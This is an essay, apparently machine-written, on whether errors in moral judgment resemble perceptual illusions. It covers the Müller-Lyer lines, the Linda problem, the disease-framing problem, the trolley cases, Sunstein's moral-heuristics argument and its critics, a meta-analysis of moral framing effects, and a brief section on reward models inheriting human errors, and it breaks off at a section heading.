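# Moral heuristics and moral illusions: how far errors in moral judgment resemble perceptual illusions

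## Perceptual illusions, heuristics and how errors in judgment are measured

Moral psychologists have repeatedly found that people's judgments of whether an act is right or wrong depend on more than the act itself. People answer differently when a dilemma is reworded, or when the same two dilemmas appear in the opposite order. They also apply simple rules, such as "keep your promises", in situations where the reason for the rule is missing. Some psychologists, philosophers and legal scholars count part of this behaviour as error. They call such a rule a moral heuristic, meaning a rule of thumb that usually works but gives wrong answers in cases its rationale does not cover. They call the most stubborn errors moral illusions, borrowing a word from the study of vision. These are mistaken moral appearances that are widely shared and persist after the person has reason to reject them.

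To assess how far errors in moral judgment resemble visual illusions, we need to know what a visual illusion is and how psychologists establish that a judgment is mistaken.

### The Müller-Lyer lines

In 1889 Franz Carl Müller-Lyer, a German sociologist, described a now-famous illusion involving two horizontal lines of equal length. One line has fins at each end that fold back over it, like a double-headed arrow. The other has fins that spread outwards, and most viewers see it as longer. It still looks longer to them after they measure both lines and accept that they are equal.

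That last step separates an illusion from an ordinary mistake. Someone who misremembers a date stops misremembering it once corrected, but someone who learns that the lines are equal still sees one as longer. As Amir and Firestone (2025) recount in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor took the illusion in the 1980s as evidence of informational encapsulation, the insulation of a mental process from what the person knows. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman added that a person can learn to recognise the figure and distrust the impression, and so never again give the wrong answer, even though the illusion persists.

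The effect is also large. Psychologists measure it by adjusting one line until the viewer sees the two as equal, then recording the difference in length. In one experiment that Amir and Firestone describe, the lines had to differ by about 28% before people saw them as equal. Blindfolded people who traced a raised version with a finger needed a difference of about 30%.

Researchers dispute whether everybody sees the Müller-Lyer illusion, which matters for the analogy because a moral illusion is supposed to be widely shared. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and his colleagues showed the figure to nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies. They reported a strong effect among students in Evanston, Illinois, a weak one in many other places, and almost none among the San of southern Africa. They proposed that people who grow up among right-angled walls learn to read the fins as the corners of rooms and buildings.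 Many psychologists came to treat the result as the standard proof that culture affects even basic perception.

Amir and Firestone argue that this account is almost certainly false. When two lines were the same length, guppies that had learned to swim to the longer line for food picked the one that looks longer to humans. Versions of the figure made of curves or dots also produce the illusion. Nine children in north India, blind from cataracts that appeared to date from birth, all saw the illusion within hours of first seeing clearly. Segall's team had also excluded more than half the participants in some of the original samples, and the Zulu sample resembled the Western ones more closely before the exclusions.

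Newer work has reopened the question for other figures. In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared city dwellers in Britain and the United States with people in a town and in villages in Namibia, and report profound differences on several illusions. One is the Café wall, a tiled pattern in which parallel lines look tilted. A preprint, *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, covers the Coffer illusion, a figure that contains both rectangles and circles. Among American and British participants, 97% saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba villagers in Namibia saw only circles or saw them first. Both readings are correct, so this result concerns which one people see first. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* describes a similar split in a comparison of the United States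 and China, which found no strong difference on an illusion of circle size but clear differences in what people mentioned when they described a picture.

Amir and Pitt (2026), in *What does it mean for culture to 'shape' cognition?*, offer a useful way to sort such findings. Culture may favour one mental process and leave the alternatives intact, permanently remove the alternatives, produce a new process, or have no effect. The evidence now suggests that the Müller-Lyer illusion originates in the visual system itself, though its strength may still vary between groups. The origin of other illusions is still uncertain.

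### Heuristics, biases and the Linda problem

Judgment can go wrong in a similar way without any picture. Distant mountains look blurred, so blur is a good cue to distance. But the same cue makes mountains seem farther than they are on a hazy day, and nearer on a very clear one. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) returns to this example, which he and Amos Tversky had used in the 1970s to explain their work. A heuristic is a shortcut like judging distance by blur. A bias is the error in a predictable direction that results when the cue is misleading.

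The lecture also includes a general account of how such shortcuts work, which Kahneman developed with Shane Frederick. In what they called attribute substitution, people answer an easier question in place of a hard one, usually without noticing. For example, someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year may answer according to how easily they can recall such a break-up. They then express the answer to the easy question on the scale of the hard one, in this case as a proportion.

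The most famous example is the Linda problem, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. This is a mistake, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable than the first.

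Attribute substitution explains the error. People asked for probability seem to report resemblance instead, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. When one group ranked eight descriptions of Linda by resemblance and another ranked them by probability, the average rankings correlated at 0.99.

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had misread "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". They had a new group rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, a format that does not suggest that reading, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as likelier. When they replaced the first statement with "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still made the error. When they asked people which statement they would rather bet on, 56% did. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics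 courses, 36% made the error on the rating-scale version.

Clearer wording and training reduce the error, and other researchers have reduced it further. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found significantly fewer errors than the original study when participants had a mild incentive to answer correctly, and far fewer when they could consult one another, particularly in groups of three. This is a real difference from the Müller-Lyer illusion, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks. Discussion corrects people's answers about Linda, much as a ruler corrects their answers about the lines, but experiments that record only answers cannot show whether the first impression has gone away.

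### What takes the place of the ruler

Calling a judgment an error requires a benchmark. Tversky and Kahneman compare their use of probability theory as a benchmark to the way a student of perception uses the physical size of objects. They note that the comparison is imperfect, because an event such as Linda being a bank teller usually has no single correct probability. People with different knowledge may reasonably give different figures. Probability theory only restricts how a person's judgments may relate to one another, so it can show that two answers are inconsistent but not which one to change.

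Much of the research on moral error relies on benchmarks of this weaker type. If people choose one of two health programmes when the results are described as lives saved, and the other when the same results are described as deaths, the wording influenced at least one of the choices. Kahneman and Tversky limited the term "framing effect" to cases where the people choosing agree, on reflection, that the two versions are effectively the same problem.

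Often nobody can show that two moral cases are the same, because the standard for comparing them is itself in dispute. The trolley cases are the standard illustration. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the runaway tram in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later added variants. In the switch case, a trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of throwing the switch and disapprove of pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five. Someone who thinks only the number of deaths matters must count one of those verdicts as an error, but both may be correct for someone who thinks it is wrong to use a person's body to stop a trolley.

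### Two designs

One way to test whether wording matters is a between-subjects design, in which the experimenter randomly assigns each participant to one version and compares the groups' answers. Because no participant sees both versions, none can adjust their answers to make them consistent. The result can show that the wording changed the average answer, but it cannot identify any individual who contradicted themselves.

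In a within-subjects design, each participant answers both versions of a problem. This shows when individuals contradict themselves and requires fewer people, because each person serves as their own comparison. But participants may notice what the experimenter is testing and make their answers consistent, and the first answer can influence the second.

Tversky and Kahneman had some people rank both statements about Linda and had separate groups rank one each. They expected people who saw both statements to apply the conjunction rule, but seeing both made no consistent difference. Among students with no training in statistics, the feminist bank teller had an average rank of 3.3 in both designs, where 1 is most probable. The plain bank teller averaged 4.4 when the same people ranked both statements and 4.3 when separate groups did. An error that persists when people see both statements is harder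 to dismiss as a slip of attention.

### Reading an effect size

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common one, usually the effect size d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. Suppose one group rates an act 6.0 out of 9 for wrongness and another group, reading a different description, rates it 5.5. If the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.25.

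Many moral experiments ask a yes-or-no question, which has no obvious standard deviation. A common conversion starts from the odds, the share answering yes divided by the share answering no:

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π

Suppose each person leans towards yes to some degree, and answers yes when the leaning passes a fixed threshold. If the leanings follow a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails), then shifting everyone by a given amount changes the logarithm of the odds of a yes by exactly that amount. The standard deviation of this curve is π/√3, about 1.81, so dividing the shift by 1.81 expresses it in standard deviations.

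If 55% of people say yes to a dilemma under one wording and 45% under another, the odds are 55/45 and 45/55. The odds ratio is about 1.49, its natural logarithm is 0.40, and d is 0.22. The table below gives this case and two others, and shows what the same d means when most people already agree.

| d | Share saying yes under each wording, if opinion is otherwise evenly split | Share saying yes under the second wording, if 90% do under the first |
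|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 52.5% against 47.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.22 | 55% against 45% | 93.1% |
| 0.50 | 61% against 39% | 95.7% |

An effect size of 0.22 changes the answers of ten people in a hundred on a divisive question and about three on one where nearly everyone agrees. It can turn a minority into a majority only if opinion was already closely divided.

### Pooled estimates and publication bias

One experiment gives a rough estimate of an effect. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into a pooled estimate, usually an average that gives more weight to larger and more precise studies. The average depends on which studies are included, and journals have tended to publish positive results more readily than null ones. This publication bias inflates pooled estimates.

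The inflation can be severe. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.10, and many laboratories test it with 50 people in each group. At that size, chance commonly moves an estimate by 0.2 in either direction, and an estimate is statistically significant by the usual test only if it reaches about 0.4. Roughly one laboratory in fourteen will get a significant result in the right direction. If journals print only those results, every published estimate is at least about four times the true effect, and pooling them gives a precise but wrong number. Analysts look for signs of missing results, such as small studies that report larger effects than big ones, and try to correct for them, but the corrections depend on assumptions about what is missing. It is safer for researchers to register their plan before collecting data and publish whatever they find. This also limits their freedom to drop inconvenient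 participants, a freedom that is a problem for the 1960s data on the Müller-Lyer lines.

### Learned value models

These questions now also arise in engineering, with learned value models, which are trained on human judgments or choices to predict what people count as good, right or preferable. A familiar kind scores a chatbot's answers. People compare two answers and pick the better one, and developers train a model to predict those picks, then use its scores to train the chatbot.

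The training data record what people chose, but not whether a choice expressed something the person values or a mistake the person would take back. A model trained on the answers of Tversky and Kahneman's 142 students would rank "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", because 85% of the students did. Its developers could catch this error by checking the model's answers against the probability rule. They have no such rule for the footbridge case. If people's reluctance to push the man reflects a sound conviction about how one may treat a person, the model ought to reproduce it. If the reluctance is mostly a recoil from physical contact, a model that predicts people's answers accurately will have copied the error, and testing it against more human answers will not reveal the problem.

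## The argument that some moral errors are illusions

In the 1970s Tversky and Kahneman compared errors in judging probability to misjudging how far away a mountain is in haze. In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), they compared the effect of rewording a choice to the effect of perspective on how things look. A rational person's preferences should not reverse when only the description of the options changes, just as someone who sees accurately should not change their mind about which of two neighbouring mountains is taller as they walk past them.

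Three years later, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) made a stronger comparison in *Choices, Values, and Frames*. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 people read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. The programmes were the same for both groups, but only 22% of these people chose the first programme.

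People who saw that their answers conflicted were typically puzzled. After rereading both versions, they still wanted the safe programme in one and the gamble in the other, but they also wanted to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that "in their stubborn appeal, framing effects resemble perceptual illusions more than computational errors."

In 1986 Tversky used the phrase "cognitive illusions" in the title of an essay. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould described experiencing such an illusion in 1991. He wrote that he knew the right answer to the Linda problem, but a little homunculus in his head kept jumping up and down and shouting that she couldn't just be a bank teller.

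### Sunstein's argument

In 2005 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this research to morality, borrowing Gould's homunculus. He began with ordinary rules against lying, stealing and breaking promises. People who follow these rules mostly act well, but the reasons behind a rule do not always apply. A lie may save a life, and a parent whose child is in hospital may have to abandon a professional commitment at the last minute.

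Sunstein argued that people go wrong when they detach a rule from its reasons and treat it as a universal principle. Applying the rule then seems obviously right, and anyone who declines to apply it seems obtuse or even monstrous. He considered this appearance misleading, because setting a rule aside is not monstrous where the reasons for it do not apply.

He explained the process by attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one. When they don't know what morality requires in an unfamiliar case, they may ask instead whether it resembles a familiar one or what someone they trust would think. He observed that law students stuck on a constitutional problem often ask what Justice Antonin Scalia thinks, then adopt his view or the opposite one. Intuition supplies the quick answer, and slower reflection may or may not overrule it.

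If this is right, holding a moral intuition firmly is poor evidence that it is true. Sunstein was especially doubtful about exotic cases, such as whether to shoot one innocent person to save twenty, because they take a rule out of the conditions that make it sensible. Rachlinski (2008) argues in *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy* that, if Sunstein is right, building a moral theory on people's intuitions about cases is as misguided as building mathematics on their intuitions about numbers.

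Sunstein did not conclude that people should give up their moral rules, because people who weighed every case afresh might make more mistakes, particularly where their own interests were involved. He thought a society may do best if its members firmly believe that one must never kill an innocent person, even if that belief gives the wrong answer in some imaginable emergency.

He admitted that moral error is much harder to demonstrate than the error about Linda, because few moral cases produce a strong intuition that people, on reflection, agree is wrong and feel embarrassed about. He also did not think a grand theory could supply the standard for identifying moral errors. Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, can describe ordinary morality as a set of shortcuts to that end. But their opponents can answer that utilitarianism is itself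 a shortcut that usually gives good results and sometimes terrible ones.

He proposed two less ambitious benchmarks. The first is each person's own moral theory. A utilitarian should be able to find rules of thumb that fail to promote well-being, and someone who thinks morality is a matter of duties should be able to find rules of thumb that misdescribe those duties. The second is what he called weak consequentialism, the view that the social consequences of the law are relevant, other things being equal, to what the law should be. This view is much less demanding than utilitarianism, since a weak consequentialist may count violations of rights among the bad consequences and give them great weight.

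The philosopher Stijn Bruers takes something like the first route. He defines moral illusions as persistent, spontaneous judgments that violate our own deepest moral values. His main example is speciesism, which gives some animals less moral consideration because of their species. He judges it by a rule against unwanted arbitrariness, under which nobody should draw an arbitrary line whose consequences they would not accept. For Bruers, logic determines whether a line is arbitrary, and the person who objects to its consequences determines whether it is unwanted. Many defenders of speciesism, however, think that being human is a fact about a creature's nature that matters morally. They will deny that the line is arbitrary, so Bruers has to show that it is before he can call speciesism an illusion.

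### Moral appearances

An illusion requires an appearance that can differ from what a person believes. If a moral intuition were simply a belief, a person who gave up the belief would no longer have the misleading appearance.

Mizrahi, in *Does the Method of Cases Rest on a Mistake?*, describes two views of intuitions. On one, an intuition is a belief or an inclination to believe. On the other, which he attributes to the philosophers Michael Huemer and James Pryor among others, an intuition is an experience of something seeming to be so, which comes before belief. Supporters of the second view often add that such experiences justify belief as seeing does, so if an act seems wrong to you, you have a reason to think it is wrong, unless you have a better reason to think otherwise.

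Defenders of intuition usually rely on this analogy with perception, but Mizrahi uses it against them. Perception is reliable only in good conditions, and he argues that contrived thought experiments, like the Müller-Lyer figure, are bad conditions. One of his examples is Judith Jarvis Thomson's case in which you wake up connected to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he shares your kidneys for nine months. Thomson expects readers to find it outrageous that they should have to stay. Mizrahi suggests that the answer depends on unstated details, such as whether you imagine that you could manage nine months in bed. To the objection that people can revise their judgments of visual illusions more easily than their intuitions, he replies that they may revise the judgment in either case, but things still seem the same to them. In the McGurk effect, for example, what people see overrides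 what they hear, and the illusion still works on researchers who have studied it for years.

Mizrahi's explanation does not fit the comparison with perceptual illusions very well. The Müller-Lyer figure misleads viewers in the same direction, whereas he describes readers who disagree because they have imagined different situations. That is closer to misunderstanding, and a fuller description of the case might clear up some of it. He gives good reason to be careful with contrived cases, but less reason to call intuitions about them illusions.

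### Five tests

The Müller-Lyer lines suggest five tests for a moral illusion.

1. Something other than the impression itself shows that the impression is wrong, as a ruler does for the lines.
2. The impression survives after the person has learned, and accepted, that it is wrong.
3. The process behind the impression is encapsulated, so that what the person knows cannot alter it.
4. Most people have the same impression.
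5. The process usually works, and goes wrong only in unusual conditions.

The second and third tests are easy to confuse. Fodor proposed that perceptual systems are encapsulated, meaning that each works from its own input and a limited store of built-in assumptions and cannot draw on the rest of what the person believes. That would explain why the lines still look unequal. But persistence alone does not establish encapsulation, since an impression may also persist through habit, or because the person wants to keep it, or because it was right and the supposed correction was wrong.

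The disease problem does well on the first test. Its benchmark is invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should produce the same preference. We can see without any moral theory that if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die. The participants themselves also wanted to be consistent. A critic can still object that a speaker's choice of words conveys information, so it is not irrational for listeners to respond to it.

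It also seems to pass the test of persistence, though the evidence is thin. Kahneman and Tversky report that people still felt the conflict after rereading, but not how many did. Later experiments have tested whether such effects survive reflection. Kahneman and Tversky also say that sophisticated respondents were as likely as naive ones to answer inconsistently. Other researchers have since found that people who have higher SAT scores, or who enjoy effortful thinking more, are less likely to do so. But these people may still have the impression and overrule it, in which case the process could still be encapsulated.

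The disease problem affects people less uniformly than a visual illusion does. In one group 72% chose the safe programme, and in the other, which saw different wording, 22% did. If the two groups were alike, at least 50% of people would switch from the safe programme to the gamble when the wording changed. No more than 72% could switch, so at least 28% would not. Rachlinski sees this as a general difference. Visual illusions affect most adults in the same way, whereas some people always answer the Linda problem correctly. He suggests that people can see a problem of judgment in more than one way, and that their background influences which way they see it.

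The footbridge case is much harder to classify. Sunstein held that pushing the man and throwing the switch do not differ in principle, and that a sound rule against throwing people to their deaths gives the wrong answer in a cleverly designed case. The legal scholar John Mikhail replied that the two acts differ in structure, because pushing the man uses his death as a means of stopping the trolley, while throwing the switch causes a death as a foreseen side effect of saving the five. The law of war draws a similar line. It forbids armies to target civilians but only limits the harm they may do to civilians when attacking something else. If that distinction matters morally, people who accept throwing the switch but object to pushing the man are not making an error.

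Without an agreed benchmark, the test of persistence is difficult to apply. Nearly everyone goes on feeling that pushing the man is wrong, but this passes the test only if someone has corrected the feeling. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt interviewed several hundred people about harmless violations of taboos and reported that none had ever said their gut feeling was mistaken. Instead, they searched for reasons to defend it. This looks more like motivated reasoning than a process sealed off from knowledge, because these people used what they knew to support their judgment.

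One piece of evidence for encapsulation is that many people cannot say what principle separates the two trolley cases. But this shows only that the process is hidden from them, and a hidden process can still draw on everything a person knows. Michael Gorman, who teaches ethics to engineers, pointed out that some people may object to the push because they doubt that one body could stop a trolley. Their verdict would then depend on ordinary knowledge about trolleys. The philosopher Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains and found that areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered the footbridge case than when they considered the switch case. Sunstein thought this was suggestive but conceded that it was far from decisive.

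The footbridge case easily passes the last two tests. Mikhail reports the same pattern of verdicts in varied populations, including young children, and both sides accept that a reluctance to throw people to their deaths is usually a good thing. But accurate perceptions pass these tests too. People agree that fire is hot, go on believing it when challenged, and come to believe it through senses that are usually reliable. The last four tests help to distinguish an illusion from a passing slip, but only the benchmark distinguishes it from a correct impression, and people disagree about the benchmark in the footbridge case.

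### Objections and Sunstein's reply

Many of the commentaries published with Sunstein's article concerned the lack of an independent standard for checking moral judgments. The legal scholar Barbara Fried asked how anyone can tell a heuristic from a principle. When people estimate how many words in a novel end in "-ing", the examples that come to mind are plainly a means of reaching the correct number, but means and ends are harder to separate in morality. The public will spend millions to rescue a child who has fallen down a well, but most people would refuse to spend a tenth as much on safety measures that would save a hundred lives. They may be following a rule about saving lives that gives the wrong answer here or, Fried suggested, a separate principle that one must not stand by while an identifiable person dies.

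Edward Stein raised a deeper version of the worry. If researchers told people jokes, asked whether each one was funny, and concluded that humans have a poor sense of humour, they would be making a mistake, perhaps because what is funny depends on what humans find funny. If right and wrong likewise depended on human moral capacities, systematic moral error would be impossible. Stein thought this objection could be answered. He favours an account in which moral principles come from a search for coherence among judgments, theories and background knowledge, and that search can lead people to reject judgments that come naturally to them.

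A second group of critics thought that Sunstein had built consequentialism into the word "error". Matthew Adler, another legal scholar, showed that weak consequentialism can mean either that consequences are merely relevant, perhaps as a tie-breaker, or that they are weighty enough to override other moral considerations. A judge who thinks that a punishment should always match the gravity of the offence, and who considers deterrence only to choose between equally fitting penalties, is a weak consequentialist in the first sense. To say that this judge is wrong to ignore deterrence in other cases, Sunstein needs the second sense, which is far more controversial.

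Some of Sunstein's allies agreed that the argument was less neutral than he claimed, and welcomed it. The philosopher Peter Singer said the argument supported utilitarians, because the standard objection to their theory is that it conflicts with common intuitions. The psychologist Jonathan Baron thought Sunstein should have been bolder. He argued that researchers cannot use intuition as the standard for judging intuition, and that many people's rejection of utilitarianism does not refute it. He added that if people who are not persuaded still care about a policy's consequences, they should correct the biases that make those consequences worse.

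The psychologists David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann suggested that researchers give up the external standard and count a judgment as an error only if the person making it would disown it. They described an experiment in which managers judged an employee who had failed to post a package on time. Liberal and conservative managers both judged the employee more harshly when the results were severe. When the researchers asked them to consider how they would have reacted to mild results, the liberals reduced the punishment, but the conservatives stood by it. By this standard, the same shift in judgment is an error only for the liberals. The standard avoids a dispute about moral truth, but an error defined this way cannot easily be a moral illusion, because most people are supposed to share a moral illusion.

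Other critics doubted that intuition was to blame. Karen Bartsch and Jennifer Cole Wright compared moral maturity to expertise in chess. A beginner learns the value of each piece and a rule for when to exchange, while a master simply sees a good move, and the master's intuition is better than the beginner's rule. A morally experienced person might likewise see what a situation requires. The comparison works only if moral learners get something like the feedback a chess player gets from losing, and it is not clear where that feedback would come from.

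The psychologist Ilana Ritov pointed out that people hold some of these rules deliberately. Someone may refuse to cause the extinction of one species even to save five others, knowing exactly how many species will be lost as a result. This person has considered the hard question and given an answer that a consequentialist dislikes, rather than answering an easier question by mistake. Attribute substitution may explain how the person came to hold the rule, but it does not describe what they are doing when they apply it.

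In *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, Sunstein (2005) maintained in reply that moral heuristics are pervasive and produce moral errors, and that people can recognise those errors without endorsing a contentious moral view or a controversial claim about moral truth. He accepted that moral heuristics can be understood in different ways, and that much work remained on intuitions that operate automatically. His reply is convincing for the disease problem, where arithmetic and the participants' own wish for consistency are enough to show the error. It is much less convincing for the footbridge case, because the claim that the two trolley cases do not differ in principle is itself a contentious moral view.

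### Moral biases with non-moral sources

Some apparent moral biases may be ordinary biases that also affect moral questions. If so, researchers could sometimes show that a bias causes errors where there is a clear standard for the right answer, for instance in choices about money, and then look for the same process in moral judgment.

The disease problem is the best example. Kahneman and Tversky found that a large majority would take a certain $800 over an 85% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $850 on average. When the same sums were losses, a large majority preferred the gamble. They proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each extra dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before.

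The same supposition predicts the answers about lives, without assuming anything specific to morality. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of saving lives grows with the square root of the number saved. Saving 200 people is then worth about 14 units, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or about 8, so the certain programme looks better. If the starting point is instead that nobody dies, the same rule makes the felt loss 20 units for 400 certain deaths and about 16 for a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, so the gamble looks better.

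With money, Kahneman and Tversky could show that the habit leads to worse choices. They gave 150 people two decisions at once, one about gains and one about losses, and 73% chose a pair of options that together offered a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the pair that offered a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When 86 other people saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one.

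Christopher Anderson, a psychologist, proposed a similar origin for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting. People may notice the results of their actions more than the results of doing nothing. Over many years they would remember more losses from acting and come to feel that acting is riskier. He presented this as speculation, though it would explain why the bias is hard to remove.

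Baron and Greene tried to trace a more fundamental moral conviction, that it is more important to help people who are badly off, to a similar source. Most people recognise that an extra $100 does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Baron and Greene asked people to rate how much benefit various goods would bring, and then to evaluate different distributions of the benefit itself. Participants treated extra benefit as worth less to those who already had a lot of it, as if benefit were money. Baron considers this a confusion, because the ratings had already allowed for goods mattering less to people who have plenty. He suspects that the same confusion underlies John Rawls's objection that utilitarianism neglects the worst off. But someone who holds the conviction would give the same answers without being confused.

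## Experiments that change only the wording of a moral choice

Most experiments on moral wording copy the disease problem, in which 72% of students preferred a sure programme to a gamble when told it would save 200 people, and 22% did when told 400 would die. For *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, Tversky and Kahneman gave the problem to students in classrooms at Stanford and the University of British Columbia, and told them to assume that the figures for both programmes were exact scientific estimates.

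Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Schwitzgebel and Cushman later found substantial effects of wording among professional philosophers on a version of the problem (*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*).

Both versions state both possible results of the gamble but only half the result of the sure programme. A student who reads that 200 people will be saved has to work out that the other 400 will die. Some critics think this omission explains the whole effect.

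### Saving five or killing one

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, tested the same idea on dilemmas in which one set of people or another would die. Half the participants read a version worded in terms of killing and half read one worded in terms of saving, with identical outcomes. The wording strongly influenced their answers. In the switch case, more people agreed with diverting the trolley when the question described this as saving the five than when it described it as killing the one.

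Tversky and Kahneman explain the disease problem by people's attitudes to risk. That explanation does not cover this result, because the switch case contains no gamble. The word "kill" may remind people of a rule against killing, or each wording may draw attention to one half of the outcome.

A later experiment also found that wording had an effect when the choice involved no gamble. In *Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2017) divided 591 undergraduates into twelve groups of about 49. The groups differed in which dilemma they read, whether its wording was positive, neutral or negative, and whether 5 or 15 workers were in danger. All three factors made a significant difference. Petrinovich and O'Neill were more cautious about their own findings, concluding that the wording and order of the cases could influence decisions, but that the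 effects were not always large and did not always appear.

### How many people the wording affects

The share of people affected by the wording of the disease problem could be larger than the 50-point difference between 72% and 22%, because each student saw only one version.

If the two groups were alike, everyone belongs to one of four types, and the table gives the smallest and largest number of switchers consistent with the results.

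| What the person would choose | Fewest switchers | Most switchers |
|---|---|---|
| The sure programme under both wordings | 22% | 0% |
| The sure programme for lives saved, the gamble for deaths | 50% | 72% |
| The gamble for lives saved, the sure programme for deaths | 0% | 22% |
| The gamble under both wordings | 28% | 6% |
| Total who would answer differently | 50% | 94% |

Both columns produce exactly the percentages Tversky and Kahneman observed. In general, if a share p of people chooses an option under one wording and a share q chooses it under the other, the share who switch lies between |p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

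The 94% figure is improbable because it requires 22% of people to react to the wording in the opposite way from the majority, though opposite reactions do occur. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) lists the results of an experiment about a man who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. The man was "Jim" in one version and "you" in the other. Among people without philosophical training, 19% thought "you" had a moral obligation to shoot, and 53% thought Jim did. Among philosophers the figures were 36% for "you" and 9% for Jim.

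In a sample made up equally of the two groups, at least 30% of people would answer differently if given the other wording. Yet the wording would seem to make almost no difference, since about 28% would say that "you" must shoot and 31% that Jim must.

The smaller the difference between groups, the less we can learn from it about how many people would change their answer with the wording. If 55% choose an option under one wording and 45% under the other, anywhere from 10% to 100% of people could be changing their answer. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that experiments that give each group a different wording cannot on their own measure the extent of moral framing effects. They instead gave both versions to the same people.

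### The pooled evidence

To estimate how much wording shifts moral judgments on average, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, searched three databases for experiments that described the same moral scenario once by its good results and once by its bad ones. From 3,613 articles they kept 109, which contained 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. They required the two descriptions to have the same expected value, so that a person who only counted lives would have no reason to answer differently.

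The pooled effect was d = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57) when separate groups read the two versions, and d = 0.67 (0.45 to 0.89) when the same people read both. These figures are on different scales, so the larger one does not show that seeing both versions strengthens the effect. The first is the shift divided by the spread of people's answers. The second is the shift divided by the spread of individual changes between versions, which is smaller when people who give high answers to one version also give high answers to the other. If the two sets of answers correlated at about 0.72, the same shift would produce both figures.

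The original result was unusually large. The difference between 72% and 22% converts to a d of about 1.2, whereas studies using the unchanged disease problem average 0.55 and all other scenarios together average 0.46.

Even that second figure depends mostly on the disease problem. Of the 243 between-subjects results, 116 came from the original problem, 91 from versions that changed a detail, such as the number of lives or the type of catastrophe, and only 36 from anything else. The modified versions had an average effect of 0.53. If every result counted equally, the last 36 would need to average about 0.28 to bring the combined figure down to 0.46. This calculation is rough because McDonald and colleagues gave precise studies more weight, but it suggests that wording influences moral judgments in general less than the headline number implies.

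The results also varied much more than chance would produce. In the between-subjects experiments, about 80% of the variation reflected real differences between studies, and the standard deviation of the true effects was about 0.32. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.50, most lie between about −0.1 and 1.1. Wording probably makes no difference in some of the situations studied and a very large difference in others.

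McDonald and colleagues could explain little of this variation. The effect was slightly larger when lives were at stake (0.51) than when they were not (0.43), and for students (0.52) than for other people (0.46), but neither difference was statistically significant. The effect was the same size, to two decimal places, in online and in-person experiments. The researchers could not test whether the effect requires a gamble, because most scenarios contained one.

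### Missing studies

McDonald and colleagues found a shortage of small studies with small effects, a common sign of publication bias, and a large cluster of results at the threshold of statistical significance, p = 0.05. They suspected that journals had preferred significant results, or that researchers had adjusted their analyses, consciously or not, until they reached the threshold.

To correct for this, they used trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies that mirror the unusually large effects until the small studies scatter evenly around the average. It added 93 results to the real 243, and the pooled effect fell from 0.50 to 0.22, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.28. On a question that splits opinion evenly, the corrected effect would move about 10 people in 100, compared with about 22 for the uncorrected effect.

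The narrow interval makes 0.22 look more certain than it is, because it ignores the possibility that the procedure's assumptions are wrong. Trim-and-fill corrects only for missing studies. If researchers nudged their results over the significance threshold, those studies are in the data with inflated effects, and adding imputed studies does not fix them. The correction could also go too far. Researchers who run small studies may choose scenarios in which they expect a strong effect, which would be a legitimate reason for their larger results. The wide variation between studies makes these explanations harder to tell apart. Wording very probably has some effect on average, but 0.22 is a rough estimate of its size, and preregistered experiments would provide a better one.

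### Are 80% of moral intuitions unaffected?

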